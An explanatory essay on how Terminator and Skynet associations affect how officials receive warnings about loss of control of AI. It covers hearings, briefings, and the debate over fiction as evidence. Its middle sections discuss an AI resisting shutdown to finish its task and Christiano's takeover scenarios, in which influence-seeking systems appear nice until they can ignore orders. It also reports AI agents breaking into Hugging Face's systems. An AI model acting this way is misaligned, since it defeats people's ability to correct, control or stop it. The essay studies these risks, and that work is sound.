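# Science-fiction associations and how officials hear warnings about loss of control of AI

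## Skynet, the loss-of-control argument and the officials who hear it

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Researchers, campaigners and a growing number of politicians warn governments that advanced AI could lead to this. Many of the officials who hear the warning already know a version of it from the Terminator films, in which a military computer network called Skynet attacks humanity when its operators try to switch it off. It is unclear whether this association discredits the warning, makes it easier to grasp, or has very little effect.

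People can warn about loss of control of AI without comparing it to science fiction. In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, the US senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) wrote that AI could grow powerful enough to escape human control, and she based her case on security incidents at AI companies without mentioning any film. The same week, Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) covered the blocking of a Senate bill on kill switches, which shut down an AI system when it behaves dangerously. The full headline referred to "Terminator" fears.

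### What happens in the films

In *The Terminator* (1984), a cyborg from the year 2029 arrives in Los Angeles to murder a waitress, Sarah Connor, before she can have the son who will lead the human resistance against Skynet. A soldier who has followed it tells her about the coming war, in which the defence computers that ran everything became intelligent, judged all people a threat and chose extermination "in a microsecond". *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how this happens. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence, and the system goes online on 4 August 1997. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counter-strike to fall on the United States, and its machines later hunt the survivors. All of this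 is backstory, and most of what an audience sees is a chase. Sarah spends the opening of the second film locked in a psychiatric hospital after violent attempts to prevent the war, and her own son thinks she is deluded.

### The argument in two premises

The real argument needs much less plot. skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site where people debate how to do the most good), reduces it to two premises:

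1. People may eventually create AI that is more powerful than human beings.
2. That AI may not share our goals.

Both premises contain the word "may", so they support the possibility of losing control but don't establish how likely it is. People who expect AI progress to stall will dispute the premise about power, and those who think developers can reliably train a system to pursue what people want will dispute the premise about goals. Others may accept both premises but still expect people to notice trouble early and switch the system off.

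Advocates use two further terms when they fill in the argument. The first, superintelligence, is a possible AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The definitions that lawmakers see vary slightly. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout that volunteers use with US legislators, defines it as a system that beats all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes it only as "smarter than the most intelligent humans". The definition has begun to matter for legislation, since a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In skluug's view, superintelligence strengthens the case for concern but isn't essential to it. The first premise requires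 only that a system have more power than people, which it could conceivably get in other ways, such as by controlling weapons or money.

An instrumental motive is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to cut its computing bill by a tenth, and nobody has given the system a goal of survival. If a manager shuts it down halfway through, the bill stays high, so a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It would have the same reason if it were given a different task. People can therefore worry about loss of control without supposing that a machine would hate anyone. Advocates disagree about whether Skynet itself acts from hatred or from a motive of this kind. A reason to resist shutdown is only one reason among others, and developers might train a system to accept correction even at the expense of its task.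 The argument therefore depends on how reliable that training would be in a system more capable than its overseers.

### Where officials hear the warning

A witness at a public hearing speaks on the record, usually on camera, and does not choose the questions. One joke about killer robots from a committee member can become the only part of the testimony that anybody repeats. The chair also has considerable influence over how the hearing frames the problem. On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee met under the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that the senators focused partly on an incident that July in which hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers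 share code. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told them that agents now do too much work, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail. The chairman, Josh Hawley, kept returning to product liability, the principle that a company that makes a faulty product should pay for the harm. This framing is far removed from science fiction. Hawley was still taking a risk, because, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) pointed out, his call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

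Politicians giving a floor speech control the text and risk mainly their own reputation. When Sanders called AI an emergency in the Senate, he said he would rather be cautious than worry about accusations of alarmism, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, which relays a TechCrunch report. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field. Speakers who expect ridicule have an obvious reason to quote such people, because their standing makes them hard to dismiss.

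Private briefings take place without a public audience. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings she held with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 as a policy adviser for the campaign group ControlAI. Eight additional meetings were with parliamentary staff only. A staffer there can sincerely ask whether this is just Skynet, since no reporter will print the question. The speaker could still lose the chance of a further meeting, because staff advise their member and help decide who gets one, and an unconvinced staffer can let the matter drop. Senators sometimes want the same privacy. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a closed, bipartisan session with Hinton, the AI campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated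 the Hugging Face attack. *Cheat sheet*, another volunteers' handout for meetings with legislators, lists "Sounds like science fiction" among the common pushbacks. This is evidence of what advocates prepare for, but weak evidence of how often legislators raise the objection.

Delegates at an intergovernmental meeting speak for their states, often following instructions, while outside experts and campaigners are there only because the states allow it. If one of them looks unserious, a whole campaign can lose its standing. The best-known case concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) describes a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014 at which seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists presented and delegates from 87 countries took part. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from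 *Terminator 2*, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the campaigners of relying on "pathos" and "hype", according to the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. Autonomous weapons are related to loss of control but are a separate subject, because a weapon can pick its own targets and still do exactly what its commanders intended.

### What a film could change in the listener

People who ask whether the Terminator helps or hurts tend to conflate its effects on whether the listener believes the claim, trusts the speaker, and is willing to be seen acting on the claim.

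Belief is the most obvious of these. In a 2021 podcast that skluug quotes, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said that he loved the film, and asked his guest whether the danger was real. A remark by the cryptographer Matthew Green shows how trust differs. Green divided people concerned with AI safety into those with problems that might be fixable, such as biased content, and those "who saw Terminator too many times". *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, by the political scientist Drezner, starts from this remark. Green's remark offers an explanation of why someone would warn of the danger but no reason to think the warning false, and a listener who accepts the explanation may stop listening.

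Campaigners can count the officials who are willing to be seen acting. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes asking parliamentarians to sign a public statement because a public stance is a signal others can verify. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the group's own figure of 125 cross-party signatories by 5 May 2026. Officials' willingness to act publicly can also change quickly. Hindustan Times reported that dozens of members of Congress promoted AI proposals in September 2026, in the week when a departing researcher's warning went viral, though they probably had not all rethought the technical argument in a few days.

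Helen Marsh, an invented official, sits on a parliamentary technology committee. A researcher visits her office to explain why an AI system might resist shutdown. Marsh, who saw *Terminator 2* at sixteen, understands at once and ends the meeting thinking the danger more likely than she did before. But the researcher brought up Skynet twice, with some relish, so she considers him an enthusiast and plans to call someone at a national laboratory next time. When he asks her to sign a public statement, she declines because she expects the local paper to print an embarrassing picture of a killer robot with the story. A year later, voters start asking her about killer machines. She has learned nothing new about AI and still does not trust the researcher, but she signs because the film has now made signing popular with voters.

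So whether someone signs is poor evidence of what they believe. The same caution applies to framing experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different wording or images and researchers compare their answers. If participants report only whether they support a policy, researchers can't tell whether they would trust the person proposing it or endorse it publicly.

### The vocabulary, and two rival views

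Four terms recur in writing about these effects. Science-fictionalization means treating a real question as belonging to fiction, which makes whoever raises it look unserious. The word comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) examined through interviews with leading advocates and observation at campaign events. The giggle factor is the expectation that a subject will draw laughter, which deters people from raising it. A fictional association has a disabling effect when it keeps an issue off an agenda, and an enabling effect when it helps an issue gain attention or support.

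The disabling effect is hard to study because officials who stay quiet because they expect to be laughed at leave no record of it. The enabling effect does leave traces, but researchers were slow to study it too. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that nobody had really tested it before their own survey experiment.

Many people who warn about loss of control think the imagery hurts their case. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI risk featured a Terminator. She complains that people come away picturing a scheming machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when actual AI systems contain no malevolence. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who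 was Yglesias's guest on that podcast, was more concerned about ridicule. She said listeners think of robots that loathe humanity and a lone time traveller, and naturally conclude that the whole thing is ridiculous. Javorsky and Piper speak from experience of the press and the public, and neither offers data on how the films affected the opinions of officials or anyone else.

The opposing view is that the films give people a ready-made way to understand the risk. skluug, who disclaims any relevant expertise, argues that stories about rogue AI are plausible for the same two reasons that the real danger is, so a speaker who begins by rejecting the comparison deprives listeners of a sound frame of reference and makes them feel stupid. Drezner attributes the comparison to the availability heuristic, the habit of reasoning from whatever example comes to mind most easily. History has very few examples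 of technologies that threatened to end the world, so people turn to films. He notes that experts do this too and mentions an investor's essay on AI that drew on *Jurassic Park*. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* cites research in which the Terminator image helped engage people with policy on killer robots.

Drezner's account would hold even if the films did only harm, because a natural habit can still mislead. The two camps are partly arguing about different effects, since Piper worries about ridicule and skluug about comprehension. Marsh's case supports both of them, because the film was the reason she followed the researcher's argument and also the reason she would not sign.

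## How closely the Terminator story matches the argument

The films resemble the loss-of-control argument in a few important ways, but most of what audiences remember from them is not part of the argument. Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes Yisong Yue, a computing professor at Caltech, who accepts that AI might do a lot of harm but expects the harm to look nothing like the films. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still think the Terminator films are a poor guide to it. The main features of the first two films compare with the argument as follows.

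| Feature | In the films | In the loss-of-control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | Shutdown would stop the system from finishing its task |
| Route to power | Congress and the military hand over strategic defence | People hand over authority, or the system takes it |
| Shutdown | The operators panic and try too late | A capable system may block the attempt or hide the need for one |
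| Humanoid robots | They fill most of the screen time | Unnecessary |
| Consciousness | Skynet attacks after becoming self-aware | The system must plan, but it need not feel anything |
| Speed | 25 days from launch to nuclear war | Advocates disagree, from hours to decades |
| The fight | Survivors are winning by 2029 | People might lose quickly or never notice a fight |
| Time travel | It drives the plot | None |

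### Does Skynet hate people?

People who warn about loss of control often start by saying they are not afraid that machines will come to hate people. Piper's remark to Yglesias in 2021 about robots that loathe humanity is one example. The neuroscientist Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had said much the same on a podcast, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). In a passage that skluug quotes, Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines "a cartoon fear". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said nobody sensible on his side thinks computers will develop a desire to hurt people out of nowhere.

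Eden (2016) made the same point to policymakers in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He argued that the danger comes from indifferent machines rather than malevolent ones such as Skynet.

In *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, skluug replies that the films contain no such hatred. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to its survival, which skluug considers an instrumental motive.

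The dialogue supports the first half of that reply better than the second. In the first film the soldier, Kyle Reese, tells Sarah Connor that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". He is repeating hearsay, since in the longer version of the speech quoted in Yglesias's *The case for Terminator analogies*, in Slow Boring, he has just said that nobody even knew who started the war. He also doesn't mention anyone trying to switch the computers off. That comes from *Terminator 2*, where a reprogrammed Terminator recounts the history. skluug prints the end of this account as a single speech, but in the fuller exchange Sarah says "Skynet fights back", and the Terminator agrees, then refers to people as Skynet's "enemies". Neither Reese nor the Terminator describes Skynet as angry or hateful, but they also don't say what it wanted to stay alive for.

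This omission matters because self-preservation is an instrumental motive only when survival serves another goal. If Skynet just had a survival instinct, developers might avoid the problem by not building one into a machine. The problem in the actual argument is harder to avoid because, as Nate Soares, who wrote a book on superintelligence with Yudkowsky, put it on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* extends the point to power, since controlling the world would help with just about any aim.

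Several writers have supplied a goal that the dialogue leaves out. Yglesias reads the first film as a story about a system that is instructed to eliminate threats and concludes that everybody is a threat. In the second film, he says, people really do threaten Skynet, which can't achieve its goals if it is dead. In The Next Web's 2019 account, Skynet's makers program it to safeguard the world, and it decides that humans are the greatest danger. Reese's phrase about "the other side" does suggest a machine that was built to look for enemies and counted too many people as enemies. The dialogue supports skluug's objection to Piper's description, but not Eden's malevolent Skynet. The instrumental reading is plausible, but it is still an interpretation, because the instructions come from these writers and not from the dialogue.

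The android is a clearer example of harm without hatred than Skynet, though its behavior doesn't show how Skynet feels. In *Terminator*, Cameron's (1982) treatment for the first film, the android finds four Sarah Connors in the telephone directory and sets about murdering them in turn. After the first murder, it eats a chocolate bar without taking off the wrapper. It has no grudge against these women and apparently kills them only because one of them may be its target.

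### Gaining power and resisting shutdown

The story probably matches the argument most closely in how Skynet gets its power. According to the reprogrammed Terminator, the company Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its machines fly stealth bombers without crews, with "a perfect operational record". Then the Skynet funding bill passes. The politicians have an ordinary reason to trust Skynet, since the earlier systems worked.

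Yglesias also likes that, in the third film, Sarah's attempt to destroy the research behind Skynet turns out only to have delayed Skynet's creation. He attributes this to competition between the American military and its rivals. He thinks a purely national ban on AI research would fail for the same reason, because China would carry on. His argument leaves open whether several countries could agree to stop.

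The attempt to shut Skynet down also belongs in the comparison, but the film oversimplifies the operators' position by having them know that they have a problem and when it began. Cold Takes compares the real risk to a coup, whose plotters hide what they are doing, and predicts that any warning signs will be confusing.

Humanoid robots matter much less to the argument. Yglesias criticises a BBC article that reassured readers partly on the ground that AI was far from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring because Skynet does its worst damage by launching missiles, which a computer can obviously do. Self-awareness is also a distraction, although the film gives the minute at which Skynet attains it. *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a sceptical article in Scientific American, also puts self-awareness at the centre of its plot summary. The argument requires a system that can take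 account of the possibility that people will switch it off, and plan around it. Inner experience makes no difference to whether the plan succeeds.

Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others expect a single AI system to become dangerous very quickly, and skluug thinks the films are fairly faithful to this view. Eden found accounts in which the transition to superintelligence takes anywhere from a few hours to several decades. A system that learned as fast as Skynet ought to win easily, but the films show a fairly even war in which the machines never do anything especially clever. skluug thinks this is because there would be no film if humans didn't stand a chance, and adds that anyone who objects to the comparison on this ground should be calling the real danger "worse than Terminator".

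### Losing control without a war

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began with the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He thought failure would probably look different and described two possibilities, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang."

In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, no machine rebels. Machine learning, which builds software by trial and error on data, works best on goals that people can measure, and these are often only rough substitutes for what people want. For example, a government that wants less crime can measure reported crime. Christiano imagines automated law enforcement reducing the reports, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Similarly, AI systems that help draft laws could get better at making the laws appear to solve problems.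 People notice and correct such failures for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to fix. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, many people do get richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Christiano later returned to this possibility. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he mostly meant AI systems, would oppose it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Neither description resembles the films, in which the operators understand their situation and panic.

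The bang starts with developers keeping whatever systems perform well in training. An influence-seeking system will perform well because that is how it gains influence, and if developers favour systems that seem nice, it has a reason to seem nice. At first it makes itself useful, much as Cyberdyne's bombers do, although nothing in *Terminator 2* suggests that the bombers were biding their time. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. *What failure looks like* also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and it is ignored.

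In the comments under his post, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Richard Ngo, one of the commenters, doubted the bang in particular. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have a reason to police each other. When he later reread the post, he found its examples vague and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

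### The dispute over Vox's account

The journalist Dylan Matthews used both of Christiano's scenarios in a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews took "influence" in the "bang" scenario to mean persuasion. In his account, training produces machines that are extremely good at influencing people, and after society breaks down the machines still give advice that some people will follow.

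Carl Shulman, commenting under Christiano's post, said that Vox had misunderstood the word "influence". He said that systems that seek influence try to increase their power and numbers, as living things do, and that when they can gain by fighting people, the result "can look like robot armies taking control". He partly blamed Christiano's phrasing, which he thought made readers think the scenarios involved no armies. Christiano agreed that Vox was mistaken. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he had meant by influence, and that the bang "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether Matthews had based the article on a misreading of the scenario or had read the scenario to fit an article he already had in mind.

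skluug quotes this concession in defence of the film comparison, but the discussion continued and Christiano's view turned out to be more complicated. He expected people to lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. Stressing this might make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Stressing the army might mislead people as well, because they would be in trouble with or without one. Shulman answered that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that saying so helps people understand the outcome. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the outcome. He stood by the image of the ignored order.

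Although Matthews got Christiano wrong, another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, could easily imagine a takeover like the one Matthews described, in which AI relied mostly on persuasion and humans did most of any fighting. According to skluug, Matthews's article also got the film wrong by saying that people built Skynet to slaughter people. In a reply under skluug's essay, a commenter who is evidently Matthews admits that he had not seen *Terminator* for a while when he wrote the article and promises to be clearer about "influence" in future.

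### HAL, the Matrix and WarGames

Other fictional machines match parts of the argument better than Skynet does. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship and turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it. Scientific American's article calls this self-preservation, while skluug says HAL believes that a shutdown would jeopardise the mission. Both can be true if HAL wants to survive in order to complete the mission. Because the audience knows HAL's task, HAL is a much clearer example of an instrumental motive than Skynet. But HAL controls only one ship, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it, so the film shows little about how an AI system might gain power over a whole society.

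*The Matrix* (1999) matches the argument poorly. Its AI villain gives a speech calling humanity a plague, and skluug suspects that people who complain about hateful machines in the Terminator story are remembering this film instead. The machines farm human bodies for electricity, though Eden points out that a body generates about as much as a potato and costs far more to keep. They also depend on people, whereas the argument is about systems that could manage without them.

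In *WarGames* (1983), the US military puts a computer in charge of launching nuclear missiles because human crews might refuse to fire. A teenager breaks in and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer doesn't hate anyone or fear for itself, but it keeps trying to win without distinguishing the game from reality. The officers can't simply unplug it, because the missile silos are set up to treat a loss of contact as the destruction of the command centre, and would launch. Of all these films, it best illustrates how people can lose the ability to switch off a machine by depending on it. The ending is less useful, because the computer stops by itself after playing through every possible war and finding that nobody can win, and nobody who warns about loss of control is counting on a machine to stop itself.

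### What an official would have to discard

An official who wanted to learn from the Terminator story would have to disregard several parts of it. The androids might lead her to look for the danger in robotics companies and overlook software running in a data centre. If she expected a dangerous machine to hate people, a friendly manner would seem like evidence of safety. Skynet's awakening wrongly suggests that governments can wait until a machine becomes conscious. The long war and the time travel both give humanity another chance after the disaster, and she could not plan on having one.

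The part of the story that matches the argument is fairly short. A government gives a system control of its weapons because earlier systems performed well, grows alarmed at what the system is becoming, and finds that it can't switch the system off. This is close to the part Yglesias wants to keep, though he notes that it happens almost entirely offscreen. It would help an official think to ask who can still override a military system and whether anyone has tested the override, but it would not prepare her for Christiano's "whimper" scenario, in which there may be no single system to switch off and no agreement that anyone should try. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, worried that readers who hear one vivid story about AI come to think it is the main or only thing to worry about, and The Terminator is far more vivid than anything in that post.

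## Whether resemblance to fiction is a reason to dismiss a risk

An official who has discarded the androids and the time travel may be tempted to discard the warning as well. People who dismiss loss of control as science fiction rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to run roughly like this:

1. The scenario is familiar from films.
2. People believe it because of the films.
3. Beliefs that people form in that way are unreliable.
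4. So policy should ignore it.

Some people probably fear AI only because of a film, and their fear is weak evidence of a real risk. But the argument for dismissing the risk works only if this is true of everyone who warns about it, and even then it would not show that the risk is unreal.

### Where the belief comes from

A risk's resemblance to fiction is by itself very little reason to dismiss it, because films have shown almost every kind of disaster, including kinds that really happen. *Contagion* (2011) follows a new virus around the world, and that would have been an odd reason to doubt the Covid-19 pandemic. The resemblance matters only if the fiction is why people believe in the danger.

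*The Terminator* can't explain why the first people to raise the idea believed it, because they raised it well before the film came out. Eden traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark about a coming "singularity" appeared in print in 1958, and to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines designing ever more intelligent machines. Older fiction could still have influenced them, since stories about artificial servants turning on people are much older than computers. Eden treats the robot uprising as a variation on the golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend.

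Specialists today have sources of information other than fiction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. MIRI campaigns on this danger, and the figure doesn't show why the researchers hold their views. Some of them presumably grew up on the same films as everyone else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, knows the technology as well as they do and considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. He worries more about a few companies controlling what people read and hear. These experts disagree about AI, and the films don't explain either side's view.

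Some critics may draw more on films than the writers they criticise do. Eden found that most serious writers on the subject explicitly reject the robot-uprising scenario, while their critics often attack film plots and sometimes attribute those plots to writers who had rejected them.

Even if someone did get the belief from a film, it could still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by its origin when better grounds are available.

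The origin of a warning matters when a listener has little else to judge it by. Most legislators can't check a technical argument, so they rely partly on whether the witness seems to have good judgment. If they learn that the witness's confidence came from films, they should give that confidence less weight, but the argument itself is no weaker.

### Generalization from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story. LessWrong, a discussion site, dates the term to a talk he gave in 2003.

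He gives two main reasons why stories make bad forecasts. First, writers choose events that are enjoyable to watch. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win. Second, writers have to choose one version of events. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes, but a novelist can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent.

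This commitment makes a story a very specific claim. Yudkowsky calls the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", a rough figure that can be pictured as a hundred independent yes-or-no details, each as likely as not. The probability that all of them come true is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it takes 98 bits to raise them to about one to four, and seven more to raise them to 32 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this story rather than one of the countless others, and someone who opens the discussion by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

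By the same arithmetic, the two premises of the loss-of-control argument can be much more probable than the plot of any film, because they contain very few details. The Terminator story contains so many that it won't happen, but pointing this out is only a limited objection to the argument.

Yudkowsky mostly has in mind people who reason from films to the future, but his rule applies equally to people who reason from films to the absence of danger. A film is evidence of danger only if film-makers were more likely to make it in a world where AI is dangerous than in a world where AI is safe. In symbols, the odds change by the ratio

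P(film | danger) / P(film | no danger).

When James Cameron wrote his treatment in 1982, he knew nothing about how AI systems would behave in the 2020s, and a film about a killer robot would have sold tickets whether or not the danger was real. The film was about as likely to be made in either case, so its existence barely changes the odds that the danger is real. It would count as evidence against the danger only if studios tended to avoid real dangers and film imaginary ones. The taste for heroic victories that Bostrom describes is a reason to doubt the long war in the films, but not a reason to think people would keep control.

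Yudkowsky tells readers to guard against absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds silly, and says the issue has "to be argued in its own right". He allows a small exception for an author whose plot reflects a considered forecast, and he admits that the rule is easy to break. During an argument about brain implants, he once indignantly defended a man as "crippled" before realising that the man was a character in a Vernor Vinge novel.

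He also thinks speakers shouldn't begin with a film, because doing so turns the discussion into a contest between humans and machines. skluug would disagree but could still accept the rule about evidence, because a speaker can use a film to illustrate a claim without offering the film as proof.

### Vividness and the cost of bad laws

A more careful sceptic can object on the basis of the listener's psychology rather than the argument's origin. The availability heuristic, which in Drezner's account brings the films to mind, may also lead officials to overestimate the danger without noticing, and then to pass laws that do more harm than good. This could happen even if nobody believes the films are true. Yudkowsky writes that the film "is not believed, but it is cognitively available", so people treat it like something that really happened on another planet.

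His evidence for this is thin. He cites experiments in which glimpsing a single word shifted people's estimates of probability, and infers that a two-hour film could distort them much more. Only experiments with film images can test that inference. A vivid image could also lower estimates by making the danger look ridiculous. An official who suspects that her estimate is too high has a reason to look for a better one, which might still be above zero.

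The size of the error matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. A safety measure is worth having if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of disaster without the measure, r is the share of that probability which the measure removes, L is the loss, and C is what the measure costs. Take an invented case in which the loss would be $10 trillion and a testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability of disaster is 1 percent, the rule is worth up to $10 billion. If films have led officials to say 1 percent when the right figure is 0.01 percent, the rule is worth only $100 million, and a rule costing $1 billion becomes a mistake. So the vividness objection could be decisive, but only if somebody has grounds for the lower figure. Calling the danger fictional doesn't supply them.

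Sceptics have a reasonable complaint about this calculation too. If the loss is the death of everyone, L is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, covered in IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, Sanders conceded that his critics might be right but said he would still rather take precautions. That argument is persuasive when precautions are cheap, but Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems until there are safety rules, and both would be expensive if the critics are right.

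In an opinion article that Fox News published after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the writer concedes that stories give people a shared point of reference, but argues that rules written for fictional machines will be "detached from actual conditions" and put the benefits of AI at risk. To measure those benefits, the writer cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That forecast covers AI as a whole, and a particular rule would forfeit only some of the total, perhaps very little. The worry about badly aimed rules is stronger, because an official who has androids in mind may regulate the wrong companies.

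The article also compares fictional and real AI to a teddy bear and a grizzly bear, which look alike but differ enormously in what they can do. The comparison is good, but it can be used to argue against the article's conclusion as well as for it, because a harmless teddy bear is no reason to think grizzlies are safe.

### The black hole that never came

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made a more careful case to US senators on 6 December 2023, at a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she objected more to religious language than to films. She compared the investor Ian Hogarth's term for superintelligence, "God-like AI", to the old charge that genetic engineers were playing God.

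Omaar's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, nicknamed the "God machine". Many people feared that it would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. In her view, "experts indulged the fantasy". Two physicists wrote in 2001 that such colliders would be "black hole factories" if space had more than three dimensions. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, had asked in the title of a paper whether a laboratory experiment might destroy the planet. The collider helped physicists discover the Higgs boson and did no harm. Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been misguided.

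The collider example shows that qualified people can support a frightening idea and still be wrong. It is a weaker guide to AI, because physicists had a specific answer to the fear. Cosmic rays, some with far more energy than the collider can produce, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. Physicists also found their answer by examining the fear, which is a reason for officials to investigate a frightening claim before dismissing it.

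Omaar accepted most of what sceptics say about exaggerated stories, but she still thought the government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks). Experts disagree about AGI, and she said that policymakers, who can't know which experts are right, would have to deal with the potential risks. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and prepare a plan in case somebody built it.

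### Jensen Huang on "science fiction"

The most prominent person to use the phrase in 2026 was probably Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. In a podcast of 8 January, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), Huang said that well-respected people had done damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He added that this did not help governments, where many people are less familiar with the technology, and asked what the experts and chief executives who brief them hoped to achieve.

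Huang was blunter in July, when he reportedly told policymakers that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that they shouldn't restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialized (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). By September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that only weeks earlier he had said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

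Huang has a commercial interest here. Rules that slow AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and Axios noted that his good relations with the Trump administration had coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China. On the podcast, he himself called chief executives who ask governments for regulation "deeply conflicted", and Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported him saying that people who warn of doomsday must have hidden motives. Discounting views because of their holders' motives would count against Huang as well as his opponents, and it would not settle whether the risk from AI is real.

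He also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said on the podcast that as AI becomes cheaper, millions of other systems will monitor any one system. This is a real, testable reply to the loss-of-control argument. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to assume that AI systems will restrain each other, although nobody had assigned the agents involved to monitor one another.

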